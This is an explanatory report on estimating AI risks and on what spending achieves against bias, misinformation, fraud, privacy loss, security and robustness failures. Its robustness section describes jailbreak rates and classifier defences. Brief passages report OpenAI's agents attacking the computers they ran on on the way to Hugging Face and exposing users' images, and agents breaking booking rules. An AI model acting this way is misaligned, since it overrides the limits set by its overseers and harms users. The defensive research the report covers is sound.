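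For most of the six categories, the published text gives limits instead of exact figures. The 19 risks outside the top five appear as curves in a chart, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the website for the results, also shows the probabilities as graphics. The researchers have put their data online, so readers can calculate the averages. Discrimination, loss of privacy, AI security vulnerabilities and lack of robustness are all outside the top five, so the average severity of each is at most 3.44. With pragmatic mitigations, each has between a 5% and a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. These limits are the same for all four, so they can't be used to rank the risks.

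The closest entry to predictability is misalignment. With mitigations, its estimated chance of catastrophe fell by 8 percentage points to 9%, so the starting figure was about 17%. The 12.8% for "false information" covers only falsehoods that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently. It excludes deliberate propaganda, scams and the gradual loss of a shared picture of reality.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates as if the risks were independent, because they never asked about the combined probability and because the same events could cause several of these catastrophes at once. Combining them that way would give at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030.

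### How far to trust the panel

The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, not people with a record of accurate forecasts. Some had volunteered through a public form, and volunteers may worry about AI risk more than their colleagues do. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Much of the gap between these figures and the panel's may come from definitions, since one tournament counted only events with some 800 million deaths, while the panel's threshold was one million. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms, but a difference that large, such as 20% instead of 2%, is enough to change almost any split of money and attention.

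The number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. There were 100 for discrimination, 106 for privacy, 103 for AI security, 127 for robustness and 71 for false information. These groups only partly overlap, so one risk may score higher than another because the specialists who rated it are more pessimistic.

The study also asked the whole panel which three risks concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about conspicuous risks outside their own field, or that the severity scale misses something. The scale itself offers some support for the second explanation, since none of its ten areas covers emotional dependence or weaker social ties, two of the harms in the study's definition of overreliance. Any of the six categories could be underrated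 in the same way if its harms don't fit the columns.

The survey did not ask about tractability, meaning how much the available means can reduce each risk. The percentage-point gap between the two scenarios is an imperfect substitute, because a risk that starts high has more room to fall. Mitigations cut the figure for dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points. In relative terms, the figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks each fell by a little over two-fifths, and the figure for misalignment fell by nearly half. The figure for competitive dynamics fell by almost three-fifths, although it started the lowest of the four. These reductions also depend on the mitigations each expert imagined, so they can't show what a particular grant would achieve.

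Panellists who wrote about money gave no firmer estimates. One was sure that unintentional bias in hiring, insurance and lending would cost more than $2 billion a year, then wrote that it would be hard to keep the harm from bias below $20 billion even with pragmatic measures. The two figures may cover different things, but the comment includes no calculation that would reconcile them.

### Modelling a ransomware attack

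A model makes such calculations visible. Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, estimate the parts of a harm separately and then combine them:

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Their method has six steps, and one of their cases, ransomware against a small or medium-sized firm, shows how they fit together.

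The analysts first choose a scenario by combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their lists for cybercrime allow 560 combinations, so they keep those that are realistic, common in past data or likely to change with AI. They then break the attack into stages, which include running code on the victim's computers, gaining administrator rights, and collecting confidential files for blackmail before encrypting the originals.

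In the third step, the analysts estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed at each stage without AI, using past attacks where they can. They put the most likely success rates for these three stages at 50%, 70% and 90%. Multiplying the rates gives a 31.5% chance that an attacker who reaches the first stage gets through all three. The uncertainty is large, because the plausible range for just the code-running stage is 20% to 90%.

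The fourth step is to find evidence of what AI adds, usually from a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks. Cybench, for example, is a set of hacking challenges that the analysts can rank by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. In the fifth step, experts estimate how likely the attack stage would be to succeed if an AI system could solve every task up to a given one in the ranking but nothing harder. They answer alone, discuss their reasons, and then revise their estimates. To save effort, they skip stages that already succeed more than 85% of the time, such as collecting the files.

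Finally, a computer draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges and runs the multiplication each time. Analysts can use the resulting spread of possible losses to estimate, for example, the chance that annual damage exceeds $1 billion. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion paper, applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

Invented figures are enough to show the arithmetic. In the table below, only the three success rates without AI come from Murray and colleagues.

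| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 50 | 100 |
| Code runs | 50% | 60% |
| Administrator rights gained | 70% | 70% |
| Files collected | 90% | 90% |
| All other stages succeed | 10% | 10% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected annual damage | $31.5 million | $75.6 million |

In this example, AI adds $44.1 million in damage a year, mostly by letting criminals attack more often. Doubling the number of attempts would alone raise the damage to $63 million, while the better success rate would alone raise it only to $37.8 million. In the same model, a defence that halved the attackers' chance of gaining administrator rights would prevent about $16 million of damage without AI and about $38 million with it.

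### What the model leaves out

The precision of such results can mislead. Murray and colleagues tested their review process by changing three of twelve estimates in the ransomware case before sending them to a cybersecurity expert. The expert questioned all three, which Murray and colleagues take as a sign that the process works. But he knew that some values might be false, and he called two of the altered estimates only "a little high". The analysts also warned that the source material for the original versions of all three estimates was weak.

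The method probably understates rare, very large losses, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack instead of the spread between ordinary attacks and the worst ones. It also ignores some links between quantities. For example, more criminals may attempt attacks if AI makes them more likely to succeed. Building one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who know both AI and cybersecurity, so the researchers have tried using AI systems in place of the experts. In one check, the estimates based on two similar benchmarks stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other, which shows that they were consistent but not that they were accurate.

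Murray and colleagues think their method could also suit biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, but they don't claim it works for bias. Bias often has no attacker and no single event to divide into stages. The financial loss can still be roughly estimated. Suppose a screening product handles 100,000 qualified applicants from one group a year and wrongly rejects them one percentage point more often than others. If each wrongful rejection costs the applicant $5,000, the extra rejections cost the group $5 million a year. That figure leaves out the unfairness itself, and it is because of this unfairness that the law treats discrimination as wrong even when the financial loss is small.

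### Why colour grids can reverse a ranking

Many organisations avoid this arithmetic by placing risks on a grid, with likelihood along one side, impact along the other, and a colour in each cell. Red risks get attention first, then amber, then green. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) found that these grids can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

| Chance in a year | Loss under $1 million | Loss of $1–10 million | Loss over $10 million |
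|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Amber | Red | Red |
| 10–50% | Green | Amber | Red |
| Under 10% | Green | Green | Amber |

Suppose a company has a 12% chance of a privacy breach costing $1.2 million and a 9% chance of a robustness failure costing $9 million. Its risk grid rates the breach amber and the failure green, so the breach gets priority. But the expected loss is $144,000 for the breach and $810,000 for the failure, more than five times as much. The grid ranks them in the wrong order because it puts 12% and 9% in different likelihood bands but $1.2 million and $9 million in the same cost band.

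Cox found that grids do worst when frequent harms are small and rare ones are large. In that case, they can be worse than choosing at random. AI risks often follow this pattern, with many small frauds and privacy breaches and a few very large failures.

A company can avoid the problem by recording a range for each of the two numbers. If the chance of the robustness failure could be from 2% to 20%, its expected loss is between $180,000 and $1.8 million. Even the low end is above the $144,000 for the privacy breach, so on these figures the company can rank the two risks without a better estimate.

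## What spending achieves against bias, misinformation, fraud and privacy loss

The marginal return on a grant depends on how well the available measures work, and researchers have tested some measures far better than others. For fraud, a British evaluation compares the losses avoided with the cost of avoiding them. For bias, misinformation and privacy, most of the evidence covers intermediate outcomes, such as whether an employer published an audit or whether a model repeats its training data, rather than harm itself.

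### Bias: audits and corrections

An audit of hiring software begins with the selection rate, the share of each group that the software passes on to a recruiter. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply, and the software passes on 120 men and 63 women, for selection rates of 30% and 21%. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a US federal guideline, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination. To reach 0.80, the software would have had to pass on nine more women.

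Software that gives each applicant a score needs a different test, because nobody has yet been selected. New York City's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. A critique of the rules, *Local Law 144* (2023), argues that this test can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women score above the median. The two shares are equal, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 40 applicants, and 32 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.25.

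An audit reduces bias only if someone then corrects the software. Developers can do this during training by adding a penalty that grows with the gap between groups, which narrows the gap but makes the model somewhat less accurate at predicting past hiring decisions. After training, they can instead set a different pass mark for each group without changing the model. The second method is cheaper, but the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. Both methods directly improve the impact ratio, but whether more women get jobs also depends on the recruiters who see the shortlist.

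New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), employers may use a tool only if they have had it independently audited within the past year, published a summary with the impact ratios, and notified applicants. Penalties start at $500. The law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must reach. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect, or whether to examine the software alone or the whole hiring process.

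Few employers seem to have complied. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months, though calculating a compliance rate would require knowing how many employers use such tools. Better evidence comes from the New York State Comptroller, who examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had particular trouble with employers who did not disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's announcement (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

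On these figures, an employer might find it cheaper to ignore the law. If the city catches about one violation in seventeen and the fine is $500, the expected penalty for a first violation is about $29, almost certainly less than the price of an audit. The city has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, so the odds of being caught may change.

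None of this evidence shows that the law reduced discrimination. Even full compliance would produce only published ratios of varying quality. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, report problems with data reliability and the range of demographic groups the audits cover. They work for an auditing firm, so they have a commercial interest in better audits but also direct experience of the current ones.

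More voluntary audits would mostly reach employers who are already willing to disclose. Extra money would probably do more if spent on finding undisclosed tools and testing them from outside, for example by sending in matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or race. Testing a product that hundreds of employers use would also spread the cost of one audit over all their applicants. A funder interested in bias outside hiring has less to build on. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) observes that prominent audits concentrate on consequential settings such as hiring and child protection, and that discovering new harms gets too little attention.

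### Misinformation: labels, warnings and corrections

Labelling content with its origin is one of three main ways governments and platforms can limit the effect of false content. A camera or image generator can attach a signed record of a file's origin and later edits, which a platform reads and displays, or a generator can hide a watermark in the image itself. A forger can avoid both by using software that adds neither. Even when a label correctly identifies a picture as synthetic, viewers can't tell from it whether the picture's message is true.

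Advance warnings, often called prebunking, teach people to recognise a manipulation technique before they meet it. A short video might use a harmless example to explain the false dilemma, in which a speaker pretends there are only two options. Researchers usually test such videos by asking viewers to pick out manipulative posts. A good result shows that viewers can recognise the technique in a test, but not that fewer of them will believe falsehoods months later.

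User-written corrections work on individual posts. On the social network X, volunteers propose a note, and the platform shows it to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with one another agree that it is helpful. This keeps out many partisan notes, but agreement takes time, and most of a post's audience may have seen it before the note appears.

All three measures were designed mainly for public posts and images. Conversation with a chatbot is a harder case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI persuasion against skilled people, with four experiments, 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers come mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100,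 discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

AI systems changed people's views more than every group of human persuaders did. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 percentage points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and canvassers raised it by 7.

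The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

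Those findings weaken the case for measures that rely on the audience. Labelling messages as AI-generated seems unlikely to help much, since earlier work cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that it did not make them less persuasive. A warning about emotional tricks would not help against a system that persuades by making many claims, and volunteers cannot see private conversations to correct them.

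The effects fade. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The difference in donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A campaign that wants to change votes would therefore do best to reach people shortly before an election, or repeatedly. It would also have to hold their attention. The paid volunteers' political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a stranger's chatbot for that long.

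The study measured persuasion, which can be honest, so its results don't estimate the harm from misinformation, but they do help show where to spend additional money. If listeners can't filter out false claims, the people who build and deploy the models have to do it, and the study found large differences in accuracy between models. Checking models' claims in political conversations therefore looks like a better use of money than adding more labels. Limiting the length and speed of replies on political topics also has some experimental support, although it would not constrain people who run their own models.

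### Fraud: making banks pay

Fraud controls act at different points in a payment. Identity checks, such as a one-time code sent to a phone, stop a thief who has stolen someone's password. They are much less useful against an authorised push payment scam, in which the victim is tricked into making the transfer and enters the code willingly. A name check helps a little more because it warns the payer when the recipient's name does not match the account. Delaying the payment gives the victim or the bank time to reconsider.

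Europe's experience shows the limits of identity checks. The European Union began requiring strong customer authentication in 2020. A report by two EU authorities found that the rule had helped lower fraud but that scams manipulating the payer were increasing, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Payments directive 'has helped lower fraud'* (2025). Fraud was stable at about 0.002% of the value of payments in 2024, but its total value rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion.

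Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse people tricked into authorising payments to scammers, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sender's bank and the recipient's bank each paying half. Before then, the recipient's bank had little financial reason to close accounts that criminals used to collect money. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, compares the first year of the rule with the last nine months of 2023.

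| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Share of scam losses reimbursed | 54% | 65% |
| International scams, outside the rule (2023 and 2025) | £21 million | £60 million |
| Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, outside the rule (2023 and 2025) | £59 million | £153 million |

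After adjusting for seasonal variation, Frontier Economics found that losses were about 21% lower, or £73 million a year. Payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, handling claims and administration. Each extra pound was associated with £1.30 to £1.66 less fraud. This return excludes reimbursement because that only moves the loss from the victim to the banks, while the criminal usually keeps the money. Sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims.

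It is less certain that the rule caused the fall, because it applied to every firm at once, leaving no control group. The best evidence is that firms with more to lose improved more. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. Firms also told the evaluators that the prospect of paying had sped up their investment. But firms tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway, and some of the worst performers had weak controls that they would have had to strengthen without the rule. Frontier Economics concludes that the rule was at least partly responsible. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes the whole fall to the rule.

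Criminals may also have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. International scams rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the net fall in fraud would be only £34 million, less than the extra cost to payment firms. That assumption is pessimistic, and the two amounts count scams by different dates. The rule may also have reduced fraud by more than £73 million. That figure excludes scams that took more than six months to report, and including them could raise it to £91 million. Fraud might also have grown without the rule, partly because criminals have better AI tools.

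The apparent conflict between UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) and the evaluation is mainly due to when each counts a scam. The banks' trade body recorded a 19% rise in losses to authorised scams in 2025, to £576.4 million, according to Seers, reporting for Reuters. UK Finance counts a scam when a bank closes the claim, while the evaluation counts it when the victim pays. UK Finance (2026) points out that counting by payment date misses many romance and investment scams, because victims may take months to realise what has happened. Romance victims make 9.7 payments on average before they realise. An investment scam from early 2024 can therefore appear in the 2025 total, while one from 2025 may still be missing from both sets of figures.

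The evidence for payment delays is weaker. Grant Thornton's *Balancing risk and trust* explains that a British law now allows firms more time to process suspicious payments, but the evaluation does not isolate the law's effect. Some firms added payment holds in response to the reimbursement rule, so part of the £73 million may be due to delays. Moore (2025) proposes letting people arrange delays on their own large transfers in advance. A relative or friend would be alerted, and the account holder could not cancel the restriction under pressure. The idea is plausible because many scams depend on urgency, but it remains a proposal.

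Singapore has gone further by letting police restrict the account of a victim who refuses to believe that a scam is under way. Police used the power only twice in its first seven weeks, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025). The country has also ordered technology companies to act against impersonation scams and expanded its system for disrupting scam websites. Losses fell by 17.9% in 2025, to S$913.1 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, and by another 17.9% in the first half of 2026, according to its *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Nobody can say which measure worked because so many were in force at once.

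The second fall may also shrink. Xinhua's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026) gives losses of S$410.6 million for the first half of 2026, down from S$500.2 million a year earlier. But the police first put the earlier figure at S$456 million, and late reports may raise the 2026 figure too. The fall between the two first-published figures is 10%.

Fraud is nevertheless the only one of these categories with evidence of reduced harm, measured in money. The controls also work whether or not the criminal used AI. British banks now have a strong reason to fund their own controls, so a public or charitable grant would probably do more at an earlier stage of the scam. UK Finance says 66% of authorised scams begin online and another 17% by phone or text. In a trial with one large platform, sharing the banks' intelligence raised detection of fraudulent advertisements by 30%.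 UK Finance represents banks that would like technology companies to share the cost, and detecting more advertisements may not prevent losses. But the types of scam at record highs in Britain (purchase, investment and romance scams) often start online.

### Privacy: the price of a mathematical guarantee

Language models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them to strangers. Differential privacy limits this risk by ensuring that a model would turn out almost the same if any one record were missing from the data. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, M the training procedure, and S any set of models that it could produce. Training is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

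Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, so a smaller ε means more privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. Ignoring δ, if ε = 0, a record has no influence and the model learns nothing. If ε = 2, one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e², or about 7.4. If someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular record is in the data, studying the model can raise that to at most about 7%.

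Developers usually meet this condition by changing how they train the model. At each training step, they calculate how each example would change the model, shrink any change that exceeds a fixed limit, add the changes together, and add random noise. The limit stops any one example from dominating, and the noise hides what remains of its influence. The noise also hides some of what the model should learn, so developers compensate by using very large batches of examples.

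*VaultGemma* (2025) describes how Google used this method to train a one-billion-parameter model from scratch. The training guarantees an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or word fragments. It took 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, a total of more than 50 trillion tokens, or about four times the size of the dataset. The table compares the result with two models trained without differential privacy. The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which uses FactScore, the percentage of a text's claims that are correct.

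| Test | VaultGemma 1B (private) | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| FactScore, AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| FactScore, science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

The loss is largest for trivia, perhaps because a rare fact may appear in only a few records and the method is designed to hide what any one record adds. Google's team estimates that VaultGemma, the private model, is about five years behind ordinary ones. Privacy may not account for the whole gap with Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 is a newer design and VaultGemma used the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2.

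In return, the private model showed no detectable memorisation of its training data. The researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had repeated some passages. But those ordinary models had also been memorising less with each generation, so the benefit is smaller over a current model than over an old one.

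The guarantee applies to each sequence rather than to each person. The same document could enter VaultGemma's training data up to seven times, and the guarantee covers each copy separately. For seven copies together, the limit on ε rises to 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, so the guarantee is very weak. Someone whose address appears on dozens of web pages therefore gets little formal protection.

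Weak settings can make the guarantee almost meaningless even for one record. *ScoreShield* (2026) applies differential privacy to document retrieval, in which a model looks up relevant files before it answers. In one set of tests, accuracy fell from 55.5% without privacy protection to 39.4% with ε = 1. That is below the baseline of 46.4%, which suggests that the noisy search did more harm than good. With ε = 100, accuracy recovered to between 52% and 55%, but the guarantee then allows one record to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits.

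The evidence for differential privacy is a mathematical limit and a better score on a memorisation test, neither of which shows how many people avoided harm. The method also wouldn't have prevented the leak of 53 ChatGPT users' images, because OpenAI's agents had direct access to them. For that kind of breach, extra money would do more if spent on collecting less data, deleting it sooner and keeping agents away from the rest.

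Differential privacy makes most sense where the sensitive data are confined to a small, known set. A hospital that adapts an existing model to its patients' records can apply the method to that last stage of training alone, treating each patient's records as one unit. *VaultGemma* warns that this leaves the original training data unprotected, so the hospital should not describe the whole model as private. But the method would protect the records the hospital is responsible for, without the cost of training a model from scratch.

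## What spending achieves in security, robustness and predictability

Unlike the British fraud evaluation, the main studies of security, robustness and predictability do not compare money spent with losses avoided. Security specialists have scored possible projects by importance and effort. Developers have measured how often attacks on their models succeed and what it costs to block them. Research on predictability has so far mostly measured the problem.

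### Security: important projects and cost-effective ones

A security budget can pay for background checks on staff, hardware that protects a model while it runs, limits on what an agent may touch, or a team of hired attackers. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, compared 68 such projects. They invited 30 specialists to an interview and spoke to five, which gave them a first list of 60 ideas. Fourteen experts, half of them from industry, then met at a workshop, added ideas, and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven others rated the effort each would take, including the difficulty of getting organisations to cooperate. Finally, two researchers counted the serious efforts already under way, and the team combined the results:

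cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term is a rough allowance for diminishing returns. If three teams already work on a problem, adding a fourth counts for a quarter of the value in the formula. Before averaging, the researchers converted the importance ratings from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4.

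The table shows seven of the projects, with ranks for those in the top eleven of either list.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI systems | 46.89 (1st) | 0.18 |
| Government intelligence on threats, shared with AI developers | 46.75 (2nd) | 0.14 |
| Hardware that protects models while they run | 42.73 (4th) | 0.02 |
| Audit protocols for AI companies and systems | 36.83 (8th) | 1.74 (2nd) |
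| Risk-management framework for AI agents | 33.14 (11th) | 0.84 (5th) |
| Specifications for testing by expert attackers | 18.00 | 1.27 (3rd) |
| Hub of security guidance and training material | 8.75 (outside the top eleven) | 2.29 (1st) |

Only the audit protocols are in the top ten of both lists. Gekker and colleagues count two such projects, but the framework for agents is eleventh by importance in their scores. Their summary table of cost-effective projects also leaves out the audit protocols, which rank second, so someone who reads only the table could miss them.

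Protective hardware scored almost five times as high as the hub of guidance for importance, but only about a hundredth as high for cost-effectiveness, because it would take far more effort and others are already working on it. A funder who ranked projects by importance alone would start with a deterrence strategy that only a government can adopt. Research into how an AI system might attack the computers it runs on, as OpenAI's agents did on their way to Hugging Face, ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness but was not among the ten most important projects.

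The cost-effectiveness list helps decide where to spend money first. A funder could not usefully spend $50 million on a guidance website, so a large funder would soon pay for all the cheap projects and have to choose among the expensive ones, where the importance scores matter more.

Small differences in either list mean little. With 14 raters, changing one rating from 4 to 5 raises a project's average by 6.4 points, and two such changes would lift the tenth most important project above the first. The raters also disagreed more than usual about the audit protocols. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells audits and expert attack testing, and two of them own shares in it. The authors disclose this, and RAND, the research institute that employs several of the other authors, had independent reviewers check for bias. But Irregular's staff helped design the workshop,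 and the second and third most cost-effective projects would enlarge the company's market.

Nobody in the study estimated how many break-ins a project would prevent. The scores can help a funder who has already set aside money for security, but they can't show whether that money would do more good if spent on fighting fraud.

### Robustness: unusual inputs, changed conditions and attacks

Researchers can test how a system performs on unusual inputs and under changed conditions by trying many ordinary variations. Deliberate attacks need separate tests, because an attacker looks for the inputs that the system handles worst, no matter how many others it handles well.

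In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the robustness of AI agents by rewording each task in five ways, making the agents' software tools fail a fifth of the time, and changing the names and formats of data. The robustness score is the agent's accuracy under the change divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that normally completes 80% of tasks but only 60% of reworded ones scores 0.75.

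Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or formats changed. They did worse when the task was reworded, and their scores varied widely. A firm choosing an agent would therefore probably learn more from a test that uses its own customers' phrasings than from another test of broken tools. But the high scores for tool failures and format changes may partly reflect mild tests, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

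Developers defend against deliberate attacks with classifiers, which are models trained to detect and block dangerous content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system for stopping jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. The system is mainly meant to keep people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developers write rules about what the model may discuss, generate artificial examples from those rules, and train the classifiers on them. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of testing but refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power, so Anthropic revised it.

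Anthropic reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries and raised computing costs by 23.7%. If an attacker can keep trying, fifty independent attempts at a 4.4% success rate would succeed at least once about 89% of the time. Researchers therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the dangerous questions in a subject. Outside testers found one against this system.

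*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs. It counted a vulnerability as high-risk if one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Added computing (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, with separate checks on questions and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
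| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe inside the model first, classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Most of the saving comes from using the better classifier only on suspicious exchanges. In the third design, a cheap classifier checks all traffic at about a third of the better one's cost and passes on about 10%. Together they cost 33% + 10% = 43% of what the better classifier would cost on everything. The fourth design replaces the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the protected model has already produced. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so this design costs roughly an eighth as much as the third.

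These savings could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Serving Anthropic's customers took $2.38 billion of computing in the first half of 2026. If that figure excluded classifiers, and classifiers had to cover all of that computing, the first generation's 23.7% overhead would have added about $564 million, compared with about $24 million at the roughly 1% that Anthropic now reports. Many more developers can now afford a protection that only the richest could once have justified.

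The evidence that the new system is also more robust is weaker. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. If the new system were no better than the old, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The designs also protected different models, and testers of some designs had different questions and rewards. Testers found no universal jailbreak against the final system, but they also found none against the third design, where experts outside the reward programme later succeeded.

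The 87% fall in refusals that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%, needs a similar correction. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of real queries, so the fall from the rebuilt version is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than either intermediate one.

### Predictability: knowing when an agent will fail

A firm can work safely with an imperfect agent if it knows which results to check. One requirement is calibration, meaning that the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. To measure it, researchers sort tasks into groups by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps by group size:

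calibration score = 1 − Σ (share of tasks in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It claims 90% confidence on 50 of them and gets 35 right, or 70%. It claims 60% confidence on the other 50 and gets 30 right, or 60%. Its score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.90.

If the same agent claimed 65% confidence on every task, it would still get 65 right and have a perfect calibration score of 1. But its confidence wouldn't help anyone choose which results to check. That requires discrimination, the agent's ability to give higher confidence to tasks it gets right than to tasks it gets wrong.

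Good discrimination, meaning that an agent's confidence scores separate its failures from its successes, makes failures cheaper to find. Suppose an agent fails on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and a firm can afford to check 200 results at $5 each. If the firm picks them at random, it will find about 20 failures at $50 each. If it checks the 200 results with the lowest confidence scores and they include 80 of the failures, each failure costs $12.50 to find.

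Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using 165 general research tasks from one benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another. Their framework separates consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Consistency means getting the same result when repeating a task, so they ran every task five times. Each task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent that succeeds in three of five runs on every task scores only 0.04, although both are 60% accurate. Safety means how often agents break rules, such as a ban on unauthorised changes to a booking, and how much damage follows.

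Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Calibration improved noticeably, and the latest models broke far fewer rules. But even the best models often failed on a task they had completed in another run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Discrimination, which measures how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general ones, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

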